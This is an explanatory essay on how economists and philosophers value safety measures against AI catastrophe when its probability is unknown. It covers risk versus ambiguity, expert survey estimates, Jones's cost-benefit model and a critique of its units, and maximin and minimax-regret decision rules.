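# Valuing protection against AI catastrophe when its probability is unknown

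## What it means to value a safety measure without a probability

Many researchers and officials believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, and they propose measures against it, such as longer testing before release or slower development. Each measure requires spending money, accepting delay, or both. Valuing a measure means saying how much money or delay its protection is worth. Economists have a settled method for this when the probability of a danger is known, as it is for car crashes and house fires. AI catastrophe has no agreed probability, and economists, philosophers and people in AI policy disagree about how to value protection against it.

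Suppose a company has just finished training its most capable model. Its safety staff want six more months of tests, because they think the model might help to bring about a catastrophe and the tests might catch the fault in time. The delay would cost $5 billion in lost revenue. If the staff knew that the chance of catastrophe without the tests (the baseline risk) was 1 in 1,000, and that the tests would remove half of it (their effectiveness), then the delay would lower the risk by 1 in 2,000, and the company would only have to settle how bad the catastrophe would be. The staff can describe the catastrophe, but they can't supply those numbers because they have no record of past cases to count.

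AI developers do face choices like this. Anthropic, a leading developer, voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* took that decision as evidence that AI had become dangerously capable.

### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that people use the word "risk" for two different situations. Economists now use it in a narrow sense, for situations in which people know the probabilities of the outcomes or can estimate them reliably. Car insurance is the usual example. Insurers estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the past accidents of similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that the estimate might shift by 20% or so depending on which drivers count as similar, but that insurers can tolerate that. An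 event can count as a risk even if it has never happened. No one has seen an asteroid end a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones from the relation between impact energy and frequency.

Ambiguity means that people can name the outcomes but don't know their probabilities, or know only a range for them. Suppose that 300 patients take a new drug in a trial and it kills none of them. The true death rate may be zero, but it may also be 0.5%, since at that rate a trial of 300 would still have no deaths about one time in five. At the usual 95% level of confidence, a statistician can rule out only rates above roughly 1%. So a doctor who prescribes the drug has a range for the death rate but little idea where in that range it lies.

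Sometimes there isn't even a useful range of probabilities. This extreme case of ambiguity is called pure Knightian uncertainty. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, gave the example of whether Norway will be a democracy or a dictatorship in the year 3000. He allowed that a political scientist could be persuaded to give a probability, but he doubted that anybody would act on it.

Ignorance is a further case, in which some outcomes are missing from the list of possible outcomes. When refrigerator makers took up chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s, they were worried about the toxic gases that the new chemicals replaced. They had no probability for damage to the ozone layer because they had not thought of it. Chemists worked out the mechanism in 1974.

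AI catastrophe doesn't fit neatly into any one of these classes. It resembles ambiguity because people can name possible outcomes, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control, but whether anyone can give a useful range for their probability is disputed. Some of the danger probably falls under ignorance in the strict sense, since a system more capable than any before it could do harm in ways that no survey question lists.

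### Putting a price on protection

Economists measure the value of protection by what people would give up to have it. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain a stated benefit, here a reduction in danger. The value of a statistical life (VSL) is WTP for a small cut in one's chance of death, divided by the size of the cut. If someone would pay $1,000, and no more, to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, then

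VSL = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000.

If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for this protection, they spend $10 million in total and prevent one death on average. The figure's name misleads people because it suggests that someone would agree to die for $10 million, which nobody in the example would do.

The calculation divides by a probability, so it can't be done without one. Suppose the same person pays $1,000 to escape a danger that might be 1 in 100,000 or might be 1 in 1,000. The implied VSL is then $100 million or $1 million, and an observer can't tell which from the payment alone. Calculating a payment from a VSL also requires a probability. With a VSL of $10 million, removing a 0.38% chance of death is worth $38,000 to a person, and removing a 3% chance is worth $300,000. Those percentages are the median estimates of AI extinction that two groups of forecasters gave in the same tournament.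 The dollar figures are rough, because VSL describes small cuts in danger and nobody can pay more than they have.

### Ellsberg's two urns

Inferring a person's probability from their choices, whether or not they can state it, does not always get around this difficulty. Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a problem in 1961 that shows why.

There are two urns, each with 100 balls. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 black. The second also holds only red and black balls, but you aren't told how many of each. You choose an urn and a colour, draw one ball, and win $100 if the colour matches. Most people don't care which colour they bet on, but they prefer to draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black.

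Let *p* be the probability that such a person gives to drawing red from the second urn. If they prefer the first urn for a bet on red, *p* is below 0.5. If they also prefer it for a bet on black, 1 − *p* is below 0.5, so *p* is above 0.5. No single probability meets both conditions, so pessimism about one colour can't explain their choices. Economists use the term ambiguity aversion for preferring a known probability to an unknown one when nothing else favours the known one.

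Ellsberg thought this was not a mistake, partly because many people stood by their choices after he had shown them the conflict. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, replied that same year that if you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back in the second urn, your chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the mix, so the second urn can't be worse than the first. This argument works only if the bettor is free to back either colour. A person exposed to a possible catastrophe can't toss a coin to decide whether they will lose if it happens or lose if it doesn't.

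The urns also give a way to measure the aversion in money. Suppose you now lose $100 if the ball is red, and you would pay $50 to avoid a draw from the first urn but $60 to avoid one from the second. The $10 difference is an ambiguity premium, the extra amount you would pay to avoid a danger because its probability is unknown.

### How far the estimates of AI catastrophe diverge

All this would matter less if informed people roughly agreed on the probability. They have had several chances to show that they do.

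In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction in other fields, gave estimates and tried to persuade each other, with money offered for success. Few changed their minds. AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the October 2023 round, which drew 2,778 researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) re-examines the 1,321 answers to that round's most general question about extinction. AI Impacts ran another survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian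 financial news site Portfolio.

Two groups gave estimates in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of AI experts in May and June. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March poll of 89 people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

| Who answered | When | Event | Median estimate | Source |
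|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
| AI experts | 2022 | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 5% | Kauk |
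| AI researchers | 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date | 10% | Portfolio |
| AI experts | 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Harvard audience | 2026 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 50% before the talk, 70% after | Kestin and Soares |

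Some of the divergence comes from differences in the questions. The 2022 tournament also asked about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' median for that wider event was 12%, four times their figure for extinction, and the superforecasters' median was also higher, at about 2%. The 2026 panel's numbers concern the wider event, so they don't show that experts have grown more worried since 2022. They do show that the estimates depend heavily on how fast AI advances. In the panel's slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's estimate of catastrophe by 2100 is five times higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, and nobody can say yet which is closer to our future.

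People who answer an identical question also disagree. The middle half of the AI experts in 2022 gave answers from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters answered 1% or below. Answers to the 2023 survey were spread even more widely. Kauk calculates that the middle 90% of researchers answered between 0% and 70%. The median was 5%, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%. Someone who wants "the experts' probability" for a calculation therefore has to choose between the median and the mean, and can't settle that choice from the data alone.

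By the end of 2024 the median had doubled, and the mean had risen a little, to 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. I'd put only moderate weight on the doubling, were this a matter of

 money, a cautious statistician might say, because only about 10% of the 19,874 people on the mailing list replied. The survey's organisers themselves think that it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its names.

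Some of those company researchers have since given their own figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gives about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gives 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition matters for valuing a safety measure because it makes Williams's figure a baseline, the risk if nobody acts, whereas an estimate without conditions may already allow for the precautions the forecaster expects people to take. Others give no number. *Top AI pioneers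 reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, which a reader could take to mean 2% or 40%.

The Harvard poll is weak evidence about AI, since its respondents chose to attend a talk on extinction, but it is better evidence about how firmly people hold such estimates. After roughly an hour, the median answer had moved up one category, from 40–60% to 60–80%, though the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who had known little about the subject raised their estimate, and none of the ten self-described experts did.

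The estimates converge only among AI language models. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 of them and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers shouldn't be counted as 241 more opinions, because the models learned from human writing, probably including the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. An official who consults a chatbot may wrongly conclude that people agree on the probability.

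Even real agreement on a probability would not settle how much a safety measure is worth. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked researchers in 2024 which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

### Four views

On the best-guess view, the company facing a $5 billion delay to its finished model should settle on the most reasonable probability it can find and multiply the harm by it, as the economist Charles Jones does in a model of spending on AI safety. On the worst-case view, it should release now or wait depending on which option has the less bad worst outcome, a rule that decision theorists call maximin. On the premium view, it should pay more for the tests than the best guess alone would justify, because not knowing the probability is itself a burden. On the sceptical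 view, which *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* defends for governments in particular, policy should not rest on such unreliable estimates, and a compulsory delay would need some other justification.

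## The view that a best-guess probability is enough

The company with the finished model can't avoid deciding. If its directors put off the question of further tests, the model goes on sale and they have in effect refused them. Defenders of the best-guess view build their case on this. Suppose the directors count only American lives, 340 million of them, at the $10 million apiece that US agencies commonly use. A catastrophe that killed every American would then cost $3,400 trillion. If the tests would remove half the danger, the $5 billion delay is worth its cost once the chance of such a catastrophe exceeds

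$5 billion ÷ (0.5 × $3,400 trillion) ≈ 1 in 340,000.

Directors who accept these values and release the model anyway are acting as though the chance were lower than that, even if nobody mentioned a probability. On this view, it would be better to write a number down, so that outsiders could challenge it and staff could revise it when a test turned up something worrying. The number needn't be precise, because the delay would still be worthwhile if a guess of 1 in 1,000 were a hundred times too high.

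The decision to release shows only an upper limit on the probability the directors assign to the danger, and only if they accept the argument's other inputs. A director who thinks the tests would catch nothing can vote for release while putting the danger at 10%. Ellsberg's bettors also made choices that fit no single probability, so the directors' choice may not reflect one either. A defender can answer that this is a reason to settle on a number, since a company without one may pay heavily for a small safety improvement in one department and refuse a cheap one in another.

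### Jones's model of spending on AI safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this reasoning to a whole country. He imagines a typical citizen with income *y*, who can consume it or spend part of it, *x*, on making AI safer. AI is coming whatever she does. After some years there is a single moment of danger, when everyone either dies or goes on living. She chooses *x* to maximise

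u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y.

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming *c* before the danger arrives, δ(x) is the chance of extinction if people like her each spend *x*, and V is the value to her of the life she has left afterwards. The factor β shrinks that value a little because it lies in the future. She should keep spending until the last dollar costs her as much satisfaction as it gains her in expected life. This is the first-order condition:

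u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V.

To get numbers out of it, Jones needs a formula for how spending lowers the risk. With the population set to 1, he uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx).

The baseline risk is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that unlimited spending could remove. The rate α determines how fast spending removes that share, and each further dollar removes less than the one before. Since α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. If the danger is T years away, α = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

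The slope of the risk formula is −δ′(x) = αφδ₀e^(−αx). Putting that into the first-order condition and rearranging gives

e^(αx) = αφδ₀ × βV/u′(c).

Jones's baseline assumptions are a 1% risk, half of it removable, and a danger ten years off. A year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, so α is 10 × ln 2, or 6.93. He values a life at $10 million, which is about 180 years of average American consumption. A 40-year-old with 40 years ahead of her will have only 30 left when the danger comes, so the figure falls to 135, and discounting at 1% a year brings it to about 122. Jones also assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people, in proportion to the square of their consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

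e^(6.93s) = 6.93 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 × (1 − s)² = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The left side rises with *s* and the right side falls, and they meet at *s* = 0.158. So the citizen should give up 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

Halving the baseline risk to 0.5% roughly halves the optimum, to 8.3%. The optimum falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to 7.2% if a year's GDP would eliminate only a fifth of the removable part. These figures exclude people not yet born. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present one, the optimum rises to 29.5%.

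Since he doesn't know the right inputs, he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including a baseline risk between 0 and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Jones told an interviewer for Stanford's business school that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson, 2026).

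### The break-even probability

The runs with zero spending matter for anyone who doubts the probabilities. To find where spending starts, set *s* to zero in the equation above. The left side is then 1, and the citizen spends something only if the right side is larger:

δ₀ > 1 ÷ (6.93 × 0.5 × 122) ≈ 0.24%.

This is the break-even probability for the first dollar. (Jones uses a rougher approximation for α, which puts it at 0.33%.) Below it she should spend nothing, and only a little above it she should spend several per cent of GDP. People who disagree over whether the risk is 0.1% or 1% therefore disagree about whether to have a large safety programme or none.

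Most published estimates can't be compared directly with the break-even risk of 0.24% because they cover different time spans. The superforecasters' 0.38% in the 2022 tournament covers the years to 2100. If the danger is spread evenly, that comes to about 0.05% a decade, well below break-even, while the AI experts' 3% comes to 0.39% a decade, which is above it. The 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers had no date attached, so it can't be converted. Spreading the danger evenly is a shaky assumption, because the danger may come almost entirely in the decade when AI first surpasses people. Jones is also inconsistent about the time span. He introduces the 1% as a risk over two decades but puts it into a ten-year model, and the span in the abstract of his published chapter is "the next decade or two".

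A more serious difficulty is that the calculation appears to mix units. In the March 2025 version of the paper, *s* is a share of income over ten years, so 15.8% amounts to 1.58 years of GDP. But the value of life, 122, is measured in units of one year's consumption. By Jones's own figures, eliminating all of the removable risk is worth about 0.6 years of GDP, so it would not be worth spending 1.58 years of GDP to eliminate two thirds of it.

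A calculation in dollars supports the same conclusion. In his slides from August 2025, Jones describes the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A year's GDP is about $85,000 a person, but if a life is valued at $10 million, a cut of 0.25 percentage points is worth only $25,000 a person. Even the first dollar spent, which reduces the risk most, returns only about 42 cents in benefits.

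Unless Jones defines the period in a way he doesn't state, the value of life should be in ten-year units too, which makes it a tenth as large. The break-even probability then rises to about 2.4%, and optimal spending at a 1% risk is zero. His figure of 15.8% becomes optimal at a risk of 10%. The table shows how much this change in units affects the results. It keeps every other input at Jones's baseline and gives spending as a share of GDP in each of ten years.

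| Estimate of extinction risk | Risk per decade | Optimal spending, Jones's units | Optimal spending, matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% | 0 | 0 |
| AI experts, 3% by 2100 | 0.39% | 5.6% | 0 |
| Jones's baseline | 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, over 10% within a decade | Over 10% | Over 39% | Over 15.8% |

With either set of units, some informed people's estimates are below the break-even and others' are above it. The correction undermines Jones's headline numbers but not his method, and it doesn't show that safety spending is wasteful. In the slides, Jones suggests that $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is easy to justify. At $10 million a life, spending $100 billion a year for ten years is worth the cost to Americans if it lowers the risk by 1 in 3,400, for instance from 1% to 0.97%. To do that, the spending would have to be about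 two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes, though his assumption was itself a guess.

### Why only the average matters

A citizen who is unsure of the baseline risk needs only its average to decide how much to spend. The baseline risk is a multiplier in the model's objective, so at any level of spending, doubling the risk doubles the expected loss of life. If she thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, her expected loss at every level of spending is the same as if she were sure it was 1%, so she spends the same amount. This holds as long as she must choose before learning the true risk, and her uncertainty about the risk is independent of her uncertainty about how effective the spending would be.

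If a best-guess probability is enough, someone who gives every expert equal weight should use the mean of the experts' estimates, 16.2% in the 2023 survey, rather than the median of 5%. A few very pessimistic researchers then have a great deal of influence over the budget. People who think we should spend more on protection when the probability is unknown dispute this approach, because it treats a well-founded 1% and a wild guess that averages 1% as equally bad.

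Jones gets his average of 8.1% by finding the best spending in each run, where the citizen knows the inputs, and then averaging the results. In the earlier example, the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2% in his units. A citizen who learned the truth first would spend nothing in one case and 23.2% in the other, which averages 11.6%, but if she has to choose without knowing, her best choice is 15.8%. With smaller risks, averaging overstates the best spending instead of understating it. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4%, its mean of 0.2% is below break-even and she should spend nothing, whereas averaging over the two cases gives about 2.9%. The 8.1% is a fair summary of how the best spending varies with the inputs, but a government that has to set one budget today shouldn't use it as a target.

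### A government budget and a willingness to pay

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley also use ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but they start with a list of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI catastrophe and ask whether they are worth the price. They expect the measures to cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their risk estimates for the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

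They suppose that the measures lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which saves about 181,500 American lives on average. They deliberately choose their other assumptions to keep the estimate low, valuing each life at $7 million, delaying the benefit by ten years and discounting it at 7% a year. The reduction is then worth $646 billion, of which about 80%, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits over five times the cost.

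The programme therefore breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, so Shulman and Thornley can say that their risk estimates "need not be perfectly accurate". The best-guess view is most persuasive here, because a cheap measure against an enormous harm is worth its cost under almost any guess. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the $400 billion. On the same cautious values, that part needs to lower the risk by only about 1 in 65,000 to break even. The calculation supports a modest AI safety budget, but it gives little support to spending the sums Jones has in mind or to stopping AI development for several years.

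Their evidence for the 0.1 points is also thin. They ask the reader to picture a vast number of worlds that are like ours except in whatever we're unsure about, and claim that in at least 1 in 1,000 of them the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade. This explains what the claim means but gives a doubter no new reason to believe it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives far larger figures. It imagines a benevolent planner who expects AI to take over the economy and make it grow by 30% a year, and calculates how much of humanity's consumption the planner would give up, every year, forever, to be certain that the AI is safe. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity survives that, a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later, the planner would give up about 25%.

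These figures are WTP for removing the danger completely, and the model has no formula for how much safety a given sum would buy, so they can't be compared with Jones's optimum as rival budgets. They are also less extreme than they look. When consumption grows by 30% a year, someone who gives up 87.5% of it is always about seven years behind where she would have been, and someone who gives up 25% is about one year behind. Most people would accept a seven-year delay in getting extremely rich if it removed a 10% chance that everyone dies, though the first few years, starting at an eighth of today's consumption, would be miserable.

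### Covid-19 and asteroids as comparisons

Jones begins his argument with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people stayed at home to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. He admits that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

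The comparison is weaker than that. About 1.3 million Americans died despite the precautions, so the 0.3% doesn't measure what the 4% bought, which depends on how many deaths the precautions prevented. On the generous assumption that they removed a 0.3% risk entirely, spending 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 a person, implies a value of about $1.1 million a life, a ninth of the figure in Jones's model. If Covid-19 shows what Americans will pay for safety, it supports less spending than he recommends. An earlier calculation by Hall, Jones and Klenow in 2020 supported a larger sum, 28% of GDP to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%, but it assumed a high value of life, so it can't serve as separate evidence for one.

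In a published comment on the paper, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly against AI risk but doubts that the pandemic is a good benchmark. People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that pays to prevent extinction protects every country equally, including those that paid nothing.

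Asteroid defence is closer to the AI case in this respect, so Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, works out the value of a life implied by spending on it. She estimates that the American programme, which deflected a harmless asteroid in a 2022 test, has halved the risk of a strike that devastates the country. Over ten years, this lowers the risk by about 1.2 in 100,000, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. Spread over 340 million people, the spending implies a value of roughly $0.75 million a life, compared with the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

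Astronomers can estimate the probability of an asteroid strike, so ignorance of the odds can't explain the low spending, at least among the experts. Public hostility can't explain it either. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA shouldn't do this work. The low spending doesn't establish what governments ought to spend, and a defender of the best-guess view can say that they are underspending on asteroids too. But it removes one argument for Jones's figures, that they only extend what governments already do.

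### The other guess in the calculation

In Jones's equation, the baseline risk δ₀ and the removable share φ appear only as a product, so a proportional error in either has the same effect. Arguments about AI risk usually concentrate on the baseline risk, and experts have been asked about it many times. No one has a record of averted catastrophes from which to estimate the removable share or how much of it a year's GDP would eliminate, and Jones starts with one half for both. If a year's GDP would eliminate a fifth of the removable risk rather than half, the break-even probability in his units triples, from 0.24% to 0.73%.

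The two guesses may also be connected. Some people put the risk above 90% because they think no amount of research will make a superhuman system safe. For them φ is close to zero, so Jones's model implies that they should spend almost nothing on research despite the danger. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues that high estimates of risk can weaken the case for spending in another way. If the danger comes back every decade, surviving this decade is worth less, because you may die in the next one anyway. Jones avoids this by assuming that the danger comes only once.

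Such pessimists want companies not to build the system, or to build it much later. Jones's 2025 model can't be used to value that, because AI arrives in it regardless. Unlike safety research, delay makes people wait longer for whatever good AI would do. In 2024 work that he summarises in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for 10% annual growth. If each doubling of income is worth as much to them as the last, the answer is 33%. If each doubling is worth less than the last, it falls to 2% or below. Even for these more cautious people, it rises to around 25% if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer.

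Growiec and Prettner find an even wider gap. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would accept about a 45% chance of immediate extinction under the first assumption about income, but only 0.28% under a moderately cautious one. So two people who agree that the risk is 5% can disagree about whether to build the system because one of them cares more about becoming very rich.

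## The view that policy should guard against the worst case

Directors who can't agree on a probability could stop looking for one and follow maximin, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with two gambles. One pays you $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays you $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. Being shot is worse than a slap, so under maximin you take the $50 gamble. If you knew that the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million, you might reasonably take the $100 gamble, but if you have no idea of the chance, that choice looks foolhardy.

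Maximin requires very little information. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, you only have to rank the outcomes from best to worst, without saying how much worse one is than another. But your list of outcomes has to be complete. Refrigerator makers who followed maximin in the 1930s would have switched to chlorofluorocarbons, because the worst outcome they could think of was a leak of toxic gas. They didn't know that chlorofluorocarbons damage the ozone layer.

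### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Someone who always followed maximin would turn down a bet that paid $1 million or lost $1, whatever the odds. The political philosopher John Rawls, who used the rule in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares very little about what he might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes that the other options might bring. Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

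In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle for public policy. Under this principle, a government should take precautions against the worst case when the conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Gardiner thinks climate change qualifies because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy can manage the large cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that this single principle captures our intuitions about precaution, and argues that several different practices from navigation capture them better.

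Requiring threats to be realistic brings probability back into the decision. The Harvard legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, notes that anyone who dismisses a threat as unrealistic has already given it a very low probability. David Resnik, another philosopher, tries to avoid this by asking whether a threat is plausible, which scientists can judge from precedent, analogy and how well the hypothesis fits what they know. He accepts that a plausible threat may be nearly impossible. But there are endless threats of that kind, and a government can't guard against them all.

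### A lower bar of proof for larger disasters

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. In both cases, the burden of proof falls on the side whose mistakes do more harm. Wrongly dismissing the danger from AI could kill eight billion people, so Price thinks that dismissing it requires an exceptionally strong case, while investigating it requires only a modest one. He criticises the journal *Nature* for an editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday, since its editors can't have had the expertise to rule one out.

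Price suggests how small the risk from AI should be by comparing it with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI should be much safer than either figure, so he takes commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

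It isn't clear what the equivalent of a flight would be for AI. Even if Price's limit applies to the whole danger from the company's model, it doesn't determine whether to spend $5 billion on delay. At $10 million per life, halving a 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe is worth $170 million if the directors count only Americans, and about $4 billion if they count everyone on Earth. The limit makes more sense as a test of whether to investigate a danger, since investigating usually costs little.

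Critics can object that a bar this low would let anyone block anything by describing a big enough disaster, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That puts him closer to the best-guess view than to maximin, because he uses these estimates, however rough, to decide which disasters deserve attention.

### Sunstein's four objections

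In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but he allowed for exceptions. In his 2024 article, he considers four objections to using it when probabilities are unknown, starting with the one he finds weakest.

The weakest objection is that the argument is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need Rawls's argument to see that. Sunstein largely accepts this objection. In disputes over real policy, precautions are expensive, and people care about what they would give up. To apply maximin to those disputes, its defenders have to drop the condition that the chooser cares little for further gains, and they then need another argument for the rule.

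Economists have long complained that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. Suppose one option almost certainly brings great wealth, with a one in a million chance of a terrible outcome, while a second brings a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option. Sunstein answers that this example supplies probabilities, while he defends maximin only where there are none. He concedes that the complaint has some force when people know a range. If the chance of disaster is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin could still require them to eliminate it at enormous cost.

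*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. A person may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when she knows the probabilities, or she may not know them and decide as if they were unfavourable. The second is ambiguity aversion, and maximin is its extreme case. The economists' complaint applies to the person who knows the probabilities.

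The next objection is that unknown probabilities don't exist. Milton Friedman, following the statistician Leonard Savage, held that we can treat people as if they gave a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that his Labradors also make choices about cars, strangers and mysterious noises. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' behaviour, but would learn nothing about how dangerous the noises are. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a revealed belief as knowledge, but it is less effective against a defender of the best-guess view, who can admit that the number is only a belief and ask what else the directors should act on.

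The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators usually have past cases to count, or can at least put the chance of a catastrophe within a range, such as 1% to 5%. He accepts this and replies only that exotic cases arise and that we are living with some of them. AI may be one, since he doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing among 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as the chance that it does horrific harm within 50 years.

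But the directors don't need to choose between those numbers, because all of them are far above the delay's break-even probability of 1 in 340,000. They need maximin only if they can't say whether the chance is above that, or if the measure costs so much that its break-even probability falls in the middle of the disputed range.

### Worst outcomes and regrets

Sunstein also gives a numerical example to show what maximin leaves out. A cautious option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while a bold option has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the cautious option because −5 is better than −6. Sunstein thinks that is sensible if the gap between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. If the gap hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, he would take the bold option.

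The minimax regret rule includes this comparison. Your regret is how much less you got than the most you could have got in the same circumstances, and you choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose both options do well if the world turns out one way and badly if it turns out the other.

| Option | If things go well | If things go badly | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
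| Cautious | 10 | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Bold | 15 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

The cautious option yields 5 less than the bold one if things go well, while the bold option yields only 1 less if they go badly. Minimax regret therefore selects the bold option, and would do so unless that option's worst outcome were below −10.

To calculate regret, you have to know how much better one outcome is than another, and which outcomes the options would produce in the same state of the world. Using minimax regret can also amount to assuming a probability, because with two options and two possible states it always leads to the same choice as giving each state a 50% chance and picking the option with the better average outcome. Sunstein rejects treating unknown probabilities as equal because he considers it arbitrary. But someone who adopts minimax regret to avoid inventing a probability may make the same choice as someone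 who assumed 50%.

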